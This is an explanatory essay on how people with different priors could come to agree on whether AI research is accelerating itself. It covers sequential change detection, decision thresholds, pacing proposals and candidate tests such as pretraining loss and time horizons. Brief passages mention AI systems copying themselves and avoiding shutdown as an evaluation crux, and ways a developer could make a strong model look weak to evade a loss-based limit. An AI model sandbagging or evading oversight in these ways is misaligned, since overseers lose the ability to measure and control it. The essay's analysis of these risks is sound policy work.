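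Even large effects on productivity may not make growth permanently faster. Baily, Byrne and colleagues are encouraged that generative AI has the features of technologies that raise the level of productivity. But how much it adds to yearly growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches the higher level, which has usually happened slowly. If AI eventually raises output per hour by 20%, it will add about 1.8 percentage points to yearly growth if the rise takes ten years, and about 0.6 if it takes thirty.

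### What the precedent supports

The history of computers is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of weak national figures. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, and according to the economist Nicholas Bloom, whom Gao Ya quotes, steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet all had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years. But a technology that never mattered would also produce weak figures, so weak figures are not evidence of a coming boom. The usual examples are also a biased sample, because they are technologies that eventually succeeded.

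The precedent is less useful for judging whether AI research is accelerating itself. The computer dispute went on for more than a decade before national data changed many minds, and a wait that long could be harmful if AI research is speeding itself up. The computer dispute was also about the whole economy. If AI research made up 0.1% of national output, doubling its productivity would add only about 0.1% to the total, well within the statistics' normal error. An AI company could therefore be improving its models twice as fast while national productivity grew at its usual rate, at least until other companies put the better models to use. David's reason for expecting a long delay also may not apply inside an AI company, because its researchers already work with software and can adopt new tools quickly.

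The economists also did not need to know whether progress in computing was self-sustaining. Computers started improving faster in the late 1990s. Gordon reports that their quality-adjusted prices fell by about 15% a year from 1987 to 1995 and by 31% a year from 1996 to 1999. There was some feedback, because engineers used computers to design better computers. But neither this acceleration nor the later slowdown in national productivity shows how strong the feedback was, because research budgets and demand for computers were changing too. Neither Oliner and Sichel nor Gordon calculated what would have happened if budgets and demand had stayed constant.

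## Whether agreement comes in time to act

Observers of AI research may not have the decade or more that economists spent arguing about computers. The theorems on merging opinions give no date for agreement, but statisticians can use another theory to work out how long evidence takes to accumulate.

### How long detection takes

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied tests that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, instead of after a fixed number of observations. Each observation adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio to a running total. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, use a result of Wald's to show that, roughly,

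average delay = evidence required / average evidence per observation

The average evidence per observation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in Berk's theorem.

E. S. Page and Albert Shiryaev later developed methods for detecting a change in a process, a problem closer to that of telling whether AI research has begun to accelerate itself. Page's method resets the running total to zero whenever it turns negative, so a long period without change does not count against evidence of a recent change. Shiryaev's method calculates the probability that the change has already happened and raises an alarm when that probability passes a threshold. The best threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with one more period of delay.

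Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's method for a change as large as the typical noise in the data.

| Probability needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Average delay in observations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 7 |
| 90% | 6% | 9 |
| 99% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 19 |

Faint changes take much longer to detect. A change one-tenth as large provides only one-hundredth as much evidence per observation, and in one run with such a change, the method took around 500 observations to reach 80%. Lowering the threshold speeds up detection but makes false alarms more likely. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), Page's method detects a faint change 60 observations after it happens. Halving the threshold would have made detection faster, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112, before the change at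 observation 500.

### Two observers with the same threshold

Suppose Ada gives self-sustaining feedback a prior probability of 50% and Ben gives it 2%. Both would support strict limits on AI research once their probability reached 80%, and they agree that each quarter's data contain one bit of evidence in favour, which doubles the odds. Ada has to go from odds of 1:1 to 4:1, which takes 2 quarters. Ben has to go from 1:49 to 4:1, a factor of 196, which takes about 7.6 quarters. He is ready to act about 17 months after she is.

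How much those 17 months matter depends on what AI does in the meantime. The table compares three cases. The third follows a naive extrapolation from Cotra's essay on METR's assessment, quoted in *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026). The pace of progress doubles within six months, then in another three months, then in another six weeks, so it would grow without limit within a year, though Cotra expects progress to hit a ceiling at some point.

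| What feedback does | When Ada acts (6 months) | When Ben acts (23 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps progress at today's pace | 0.5 years' worth of progress at today's pace | 1.9 years' worth |
| Doubles the pace every year | 0.6 years' worth | 4.0 years' worth |
| Causes a takeoff within a year | 0.7 years' worth, at twice today's pace | The takeoff ended 11 months earlier |

In the first case, Ben's delay may do little harm. In the last, the two agree only after it is too late for limits to help. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 17 months could use up most of that time.

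These figures assume that Ada and Ben agree on how to read the data. If Ben thought each quarter's evidence had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, he would need about seven years. An observer who started at one in a million would need five and a half years even at one bit a quarter.

### Why the clearest evidence comes late

Early in a takeoff, the pace of progress is only slightly above normal, so measurements can hardly distinguish it from ordinary progress. The evidence grows with the square of the difference between the actual pace and the normal one, so most of it arrives near the end of the takeoff.

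Suppose the one-year takeoff is under way, and Ada and Ben measure the pace once a quarter with a typical error of half of today's pace. The table shows the probability that each would typically give to a takeoff if the alternative is a constant pace, and if it is a surge that matches the takeoff for six months and then levels off.

| Months | Average pace that quarter | Constant pace as the alternative: Ada, Ben | Surge as the alternative: Ada, Ben |
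|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.15 times today's | 51%, 2% | 50%, 2% |
| 6 | 1.6 times | 69%, 4% | 50%, 2% |
| 9 | 2.8 times | 99.9%, 96% | 93%, 22% |

If the only alternative is a constant pace, Ada and Ben both pass 80% with the same report, nine months in. Their priors now make no difference to when they act, because so much evidence arrives at once. But they have only three months left, and setting up and enforcing limits could take longer.

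If a surge is possible, the first six months provide no evidence about which process is under way. Ben is still at 22% after nine months, and by the time his next report comes, the takeoff is over. Measuring more often would help him, even if the total precision stayed the same. With monthly figures, he would pass 80% in month 10.

The same early readings can produce a false alarm. Suppose a surge is under way, but Ada has considered only a takeoff or a constant pace. Her probability for a takeoff rises to 69% after six months, then falls to about 26% when the next report shows that the pace has levelled off. If her threshold had been 65%, she would have called for strict limits three months before that report.

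Slower acceleration leaves more time to act. If the pace doubles every year and the alternative is a constant pace, Ada passes 80% after four quarterly reports and Ben after six. Progress is then 2 to 3 times as fast as today, and they still have time to respond. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects slower progress because developers have to test applications such as self-driving cars in the real world, which takes time. This limit is weaker for AI research itself, much of which happens on a company's own computers.

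### Older versions of the problem

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change its course but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choices that people could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong.

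Climate economists have estimated the delay. In 1999 David Kelly and Charles Kolstad modelled a planner who uses Bayes' rule to learn about the climate from temperature records. Random weather hides the warming signal, and learning took about 90 years, according to *Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (Kelly and Tan, 2013). In Kelly and Tan's own model, it takes about 80 years on average to estimate the warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases to within 5%.

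However, the planner can usually rule out extreme warming much sooner, after 9 to 15 years on average. This is because eventual warming is proportional to 1/(1 − f), where f measures how much of one year's warming carries over to the next. If f is 0.65, doubling greenhouse gases causes 2.8°C of warming, and the planner can soon reject the values of f that would cause extreme warming. But if f is 0.81, the warming is about 5°C, and increasing f slightly to 0.85 would make it 6.5°C. Telling such similar values apart can take 90 years or more.

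So good news about the climate tends to arrive sooner than bad news. The same may be true of AI research, since moderate results would soon count against the most extreme forecasts. But the comparison is limited, because the climate provides one global average temperature a year however fast it warms, while AI progress becomes easier to measure as it accelerates.

Kelly and Tan also found that the planner should act before learning the answer. A planner who expected to learn would cut emissions by 19% and adjust later, while one who could never learn would cut them by 38% as insurance against extreme warming.

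Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained in 1974 why the prospect of learning can favour caution when a decision is irreversible. The option to wait has its own value, now called *quasi-option value*, because people can use what they learn in the meantime. Suppose fully automating AI research would bring $10 billion a year for two years if it is safe, and cause an irreversible loss of $100 billion if it is not. A regulator puts the chance of the loss at 10%.

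- Automating now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = $8 billion.
- Waiting a year, learning whether it is safe and automating only if it is has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = $9 billion.

A regulator who compared automating now with never automating would go ahead, because automating now is worth $8 billion and never automating is worth nothing. Adding the option to wait lowers the risk above which caution is better from about 17% to 9%. If Ada thought the chance of the loss was 50% and Ben thought it was 2%, they would still disagree about what to do, because Ben would still automate now.

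Waiting is also valuable only if the regulator learns something in the meantime. If the best evidence comes from watching automated research run, stopping that research would stop much of the learning. A similar problem arises in Kelly and Tan's model, where temperature records are more informative when the planet is warmer.

### The case that agreement will come too late

A clear public warning might lead observers to agree before the statistics settle the question. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that no such warning is coming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. He cites a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored the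 smoke. On Yudkowsky's account, people hesitate because they fear looking foolish.

Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but when it rings, everyone knows that leaving is socially acceptable. The alarm makes this common knowledge, in the sense used in Aumann's theorem. AI has no equivalent. Yudkowsky adds that major technologies have often seemed decades away five years before they arrived, even to many scientists.

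*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* supports this by listing candidate alarms, such as winning at chess or Go and passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. AI has reached these milestones, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. They were often right not to, since programs that won at chess could do little else. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni has proposed watching for "canaries", early achievements that would warn of AGI. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, objects that canaries help only if they come well before AGI.

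The events of November 2026 are mixed evidence for Yudkowsky's argument. Several prominent forecasters changed their views within days of METR's assessment, so a report from a trusted source can partly serve as an alarm. But Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they should have changed their views months earlier, based on what AI companies were already saying, and notes that many sceptics remain. If a takeoff were a year away, a delay of a few months would use up a large part of the time available.

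### Acting without agreeing

Ada and Ben do not have to agree about AI to agree about what to do. They should act when

odds of self-sustaining feedback > cost of a false alarm / loss avoided by acting in time

Their 80% threshold means odds of 4 to 1, so it makes sense only if acting needlessly would do four times as much harm as acting in time would prevent. If a takeoff could be catastrophic, the threshold should be far lower for any measure that would prevent the catastrophe while doing only moderate harm.

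| Loss avoided, compared with the cost of a false alarm | Threshold | Ada waits | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-quarter as large | 80% | 2 quarters | 7.6 quarters |
| Equal | 50% | 0 | 5.6 quarters |
| 10 times as large | 9% | 0 | 2.3 quarters |
| 49 times as large | 2% | 0 | 0 |

Many people who want action now are far from certain. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whom Häggström quotes, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Mowshowitz thinks AI that can take over AI research is less than 50% likely to arrive in 2027, but argues that any plan has to work either way.

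Low thresholds also mean frequent false alarms. Someone who acts as soon as their probability reaches 9% should expect to be wrong about ten times out of eleven. That is reasonable for measures that are easy to take and reverse, but much harder to justify for a long halt to AI development. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. A needless pause also delays benefits such as medical treatments. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warns that stopping and later resuming in a worse position could be a blunder.

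Preparing to act requires less sacrifice than acting, and people with different beliefs have already agreed on it. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The statement says it is hard to predict how much automation will speed up progress, but argues that society may need "the option to buy time", which is close to Arrow and Fisher's reasoning. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm also establishes common knowledge.

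People agree less when they have to choose actual limits. Leicht argues that even people who doubt an intelligence explosion can support pacing, because AI-assisted research may still move faster than institutions can respond. But Leicht says nobody knows what pacing means in practice. It could mean giving AI developers less computing power, requiring them to pass safety tests before continuing, or capping how fast they progress. Ada and Ben could both sign a statement in favour of pacing and then oppose each other's version of it.

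They could instead agree in advance on a trigger, such as adopting strict limits if at least two of three laboratories report accelerating progress with staff and chips held constant. Each report has a 50% chance of being positive if feedback is self-sustaining and a 10% chance if it is not, as in the first example of such tests. Ada gives the trigger a 26% chance of being met, and Ben gives it 3.7%. Ben might accept it because he expects the limits never to apply, and Ada might drop her demand for limits now in exchange for it.

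This bargain has two weaknesses. Even if feedback is self-sustaining, the trigger has only a 50% chance of being met. And if it is met, Ben's probability rises only to 27%, which is below his threshold of 80%. He will then want to back out, so the agreement has to be binding before the results arrive.

People may also dispute whether the trigger has been met. They already disagree about Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace, which Cotra thinks the company has crossed. Suppose measurements of the pace have a typical error of 0.4. When the pace is exactly 2 times the old one, half the measurements will fall below 2. The pace has to reach about 2.5 before 90% of them exceed 2. If the pace doubles every year, getting from 2 to 2.5 takes about four months, during which each side can cite a measurement in its favour. An agreement can shorten the dispute by naming who measures the pace, on what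 date, and what happens if the result is unclear.

A permanent limit would not need a trigger. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least a set number of months earlier, perhaps nine. Companies would then have to wait nine months before using a new model to help build its successors, which would rule out doublings every three months or six weeks driven by ever-newer models. Such a limit would slow a takeoff even if Ben never came to believe in one. But it would burden companies every year, whether or not feedback was self-sustaining, and Ben would have to accept that burden while still thinking there was a 98% chance that the danger was imaginary.

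## Observations that would move both sides

Ada and Ben can commit to a trigger only if both accept the test it depends on. Much of the published evidence on AI progress would make a poor trigger, because one camp thinks the results would be about the same whether or not feedback is self-sustaining. Before running a test, researchers can check whether each side expects to learn anything from it.

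### How much each side expects to learn

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed comparing experiments by how much information a person expects from them. He measured uncertainty by its entropy. For a hypothesis with probability p, this is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero as the person becomes certain either way. Then

expected information = H(probability now) − average of H(probability afterwards)

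The average covers every possible result, each weighted by how likely the person thinks it is. Expected information measures *diagnosticity*, which is how far a person expects an observation to separate two hypotheses, given their own signal model. The same experiment can therefore be highly diagnostic for Ada and barely diagnostic for Ben.

Suppose Ada thinks there is a 50% chance that feedback is self-sustaining, and Ben thinks there is a 2% chance. They could wait to see whether new releases beat a benchmark trend. Ada thinks the releases have a 90% chance of beating it if feedback is self-sustaining and a 20% chance if it is not. Ben suspects developers of tuning their models to the benchmark, so he puts those chances at 90% and 80%. Alternatively, they could use a preregistered test, for which researchers publish the method and pass mark before collecting data. Ada and Ben both think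 a pass has an 80% chance if feedback is self-sustaining and a 20% chance if it is not.

| Expected information, in bits | Ada | Ben | Ben, if he started at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark record | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.014 |
| Preregistered test | 0.28 | 0.023 | 0.28 |

Ada would choose the benchmark record for herself, but Ben expects over 20 times as much information from the test as from the benchmark record. Both of his figures are small partly because he is already so confident that he has only 0.14 bits of uncertainty to lose. The last column removes the effect of his prior and shows that the benchmark is uninformative to him because of his signal model.

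Suppose three independent results of one kind then arrive.

| Results | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Three releases beat the benchmark trend | 99% | 3% |
| Three tests passed | 98% | 57% |
| Three releases miss the benchmark trend | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Three tests failed | 1.5% | 0.03% |

The benchmark record can still narrow their disagreement if releases fail to beat the trend, because even Ben expects releases to beat it if feedback is self-sustaining. Only the test can narrow their disagreement whichever way the result goes.

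Lindley's measure does not show whether a result should raise or lower an observer's estimate. Someone who thinks an unreliable company is especially likely to announce a doubling would expect to learn from the announcement, but would lower their estimate after hearing it. Ada and Ben should therefore check that they agree on the direction of the evidence as well as its strength.

Even with a good test, each expects the other's probability to change more than their own. Before a single test, Ben thinks failure is likely and expects Ada's probability to fall to 33% on average, while Ada expects his to rise only to 4%.

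### What happens when opponents look for tests together

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its 22 participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts on the subject, gave a median of 20%. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong track records, gave 0.12%.

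The participants searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their forecasts the most. One was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Neither group moved far towards the other during the study. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the best cruxes would close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

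This result is discouraging, but the question was unusually hard to test. A finding from 2029 can be weak evidence about 2100 if the two sides also disagree about what will happen in between. Whether AI is speeding up AI research is a question about the present, so near-term evidence should be more useful for deciding between the two views.

In November 2025, people behind the scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which expects AI to spread slowly, published a statement agreeing that most existing benchmarks would probably saturate soon, that AI might still fail at mundane tasks, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. If both sides expect benchmarks to saturate, saturation gives neither a reason to change its mind.

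### Five candidate tests

The table gives each camp's main prediction for five kinds of evidence that researchers could collect. Individual observers may expect something in between.

| Observation | Claim it tests | Strong-feedback prediction | Weak-feedback prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen teams get a new model early | Attribution | Their research speeds up a lot | Little changes, because chips and review limit the pace |
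| Efficiency gains with chips and staff held constant | Self-sustaining feedback | Each doubling takes less time than the last | Each doubling takes longer |
| Rival forecasts registered in advance | Speed-up | Growth steepens again | Growth levels off or slows |
| The same measurement at several labs | Attribution | Labs speed up as their AI researchers improve | Labs speed up when they adopt a new method or catch up |
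| Critics inspect redacted evidence | Attribution | Critics raise their estimates | The evidence remains unclear |

### Early access for random teams

A laboratory could give a new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams six weeks before the rest. Everyone would keep their existing AI tools, so staff would have less reason to refuse than the developers in METR's second trial, who had to do half their work without AI. Outside judges who did not know which teams had early access could compare the research results.

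If teams with the new model share code and ideas, the other teams also speed up, and the smaller difference could hide the model's effect. Moving chips to the faster teams would exaggerate the effect. Under Redwood Research's conversion, a model that makes staff 1.5 times as productive speeds up research by 25% with chips held constant. If managers also move a quarter of the slower teams' chips to the faster ones, the faster teams will appear to be ahead by 57%. The laboratory would therefore have to fix each team's chips in advance.

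The trial would measure only the gain from one model to the next, over a few weeks. A large gain should persuade Ben that AI speeds up research, but he could still reasonably expect later improvements to become harder to find.

Anthropic already repeats some tests with each new model. In one, described in *When AI builds itself*, models have to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Keeping the task the same makes the models easy to compare, but speeding up code is only one part of research.

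Anthropic ran another test that is closer to research judgement. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. These percentages show progress between models, but they don't show that models have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly. Both camps would expect better models to score higher, so the results do little to show which camp is right about feedback.

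### Efficiency gains on a fixed stock of chips

The most direct test of self-sustaining feedback would be to hold a group's chips and staff constant, let the group use the AI systems it improves, and time each doubling of efficiency. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. With the exponents from the earlier examples, the next two take 3.5 and 3 months if feedback is self-sustaining, and 4.9 and 6.1 months if it is not. The group would finish its third doubling after 10.5 months in the first case and 15 in the second.

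Recent improvement was slower than this. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimated efficiency gains by combining public training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With the amount of computing held fixed, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. If these multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, doubling roughly every 13 months. Three doublings would then take about three years, so a useful test would need a narrower task on which AI can make faster progress.

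A narrow task may have a ceiling, in which case progress on it slows even if AI research as a whole has self-sustaining feedback. Staff may also bring in ideas from outside, making progress look more self-sufficient than it is. And gains on small systems may not carry over to large ones. In one Anthropic project, AI agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best achievable result, while two human researchers closed 23%. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Davidson points out that some new algorithms may work only at larger scales, which a group with a fixed stock of chips could never reach.

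The two sides would also have to agree on how to count better data. The attribution claim counts data as a separate input, but AI systems can write and filter training data. Ada might count that as AI doing research and Ben as more data. If they don't settle this before the results arrive, each can choose the definition that suits their view.

### Forecasts registered in advance

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that she had been much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

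Publishing percentiles makes it possible to score a forecast like this, but the measurements were already becoming less precise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes all three of Cotra's figures. If one observer predicts that horizons will double every three months and another predicts every four, their predictions will differ by a factor of two after a year. That is only about one standard error if the interval stays that wide. Even a measurement that exactly matched the first prediction would favour it over the second by less than 2 to 1.

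The main difficulty is the tasks, because METR's test had few very long ones and the best models were close to solving most of them. Kinniment and colleagues updated the tests in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks could test the two sides' views better than coding tests because the sides disagree about how soon AI will acquire research judgement. But people have to grade these tasks, so both sides would need to accept the graders and their criteria beforehand.

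Forecasters also have to choose their units carefully. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Anthropic reports that its models could handle tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. The first rise was 22-fold and the second 8-fold, but much of the first was in the easier range, so the second may have taken more real progress.

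Doubling times appear more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

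Ada and Ben should register full distributions, because a median does not show how much a near miss would surprise them. Suppose they forecast next year's gain on AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Ada expects 45 points and Ben 27, both with a standard deviation of 8. A gain of 45 would favour Ada's forecast by about 13 to 1, but a gain of 38 would favour it by less than 2 to 1, though it is well above Ben's median. Each should also state how much growth in chips and staff the forecast assumes. Otherwise Ben can attribute a large gain to a surge in spending, and Ada can attribute a small one to a chip shortage.

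A second measure could be based on real work. Naam trusts OpenAI's and Google's internal figures more than benchmarks and has called on Anthropic to release comparable data. If forecasters who expect strong feedback registered accurate predictions of those figures, he would find it hard to dismiss the result as an artefact of benchmarks.

### The same measurement at several labs

If AI is causing the acceleration, companies whose AI systems are equally capable at research should speed up at about the same time. If the cause is instead the adoption of a new method or recovery from mistakes, the timing should depend on each company's history. To tell these explanations apart, observers need the same measurement from several companies.

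Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers by *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of

−log(probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next)

so a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale. Pachocki published the figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training.

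*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after the trend steepened in February. The new slope is 7.1 times the old one. Most benchmark estimates of acceleration are around a factor of 2, so at first sight this is much stronger evidence for the speed-up claim.

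gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out. Over nine months, the steep trend amounts to a fall of about 0.117. Two years of missed progress plus nine months of normal progress would explain it if the normal rate were about 0.043 a year. That is roughly twice the measured rate before 2026, which is plausible because the measured rate includes the years of failure.

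If OpenAI was catching up, its loss should fall more slowly in 2027, while strong-feedback observers would expect the steep slope to last. Other developers' loss curves would also help, because there is no reason to expect that those developers lost the same two years. If every laboratory's curve steepened in the same months, that would count against gw's account. It would not prove that AI was responsible, since a new generation of chips could reach all the laboratories at once.

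Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises further doubts about the numbers. OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI says the sample is small.

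Anthropic replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's own loss curve and explained that loss covers only pretraining, so it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these examples.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
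| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but only the third-highest score. A company's progress could therefore accelerate sharply without any change in the trend of its loss. An observer who looked only at loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025.

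Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so only the slopes of their curves can be compared, as oaoage explains. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build a shared dataset. They worry more that if a certain loss triggered limits on development, as Pachocki suggests, a company could make a strong model look weak. For example, a model trained never to produce the letter Z would give it probability zero and so have an infinite loss on any text containing one, although it could still be very capable. Auditors would probably notice this trick, but subtler ones may be hard to distinguish from honest changes in training.

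*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also summarises Anthropic's concern that a limit on loss would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Ada and Ben would therefore do better to combine loss with a capability index. Kaplan also favours combining several measures. They would also do better to ask for the computing power used to train each model, since larger training runs lower loss without any help from AI researchers.

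### Opening the evidence to critics

Anthropic proposed three public measures in September 2026: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Some of these are more relevant to the dispute than others.

The share of research tasks that AI performs is relevant to whether faster progress can be attributed to AI, but it is easy to misread. AI could perform 90% of the tasks in a project while people still made the few decisions that determined its pace. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company distinguishes between AI that collaborates with people and AI that leads. Evidence of AI leading would be more informative. The oversight measure concerns risk and provides little evidence about acceleration.

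Figures on computing would be the most useful of the three for this dispute. Tadepalli thinks extra chips for experiments may explain much of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. A year-by-year record could show whether the number of those chips began to grow faster. Anthropic considers computing one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify.

None of these measures replaces the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. The company could show that evidence to a small group, including known critics such as Naam or Tadepalli, who agreed not to disclose technical details. Each reviewer would publish their probability that the attribution claim is true, before and after seeing the evidence. Anthropic already plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so the main change would be choosing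 some of them for their scepticism.

Outsiders would learn more from a critic's change of mind than from the agreement of someone who already believed the claim. Suppose Ada and Ben both think a particular critic has a 50% chance of coming to accept the claim if it is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The critic's acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 10, compared with the 2 to 4 that the earlier readers gave METR's judgement. If the critic is not persuaded, the ratio is 0.53, so Ada should lower her estimate.

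This kind of review could mislead if the company chose the critics or decided what they saw, or if reviewers softened their conclusions to keep their access. It could also leave the disagreement unresolved. METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so critics and believers might interpret the same files differently. Their published explanations could still show outsiders which signal models they were using and which further measurement would distinguish between those models.
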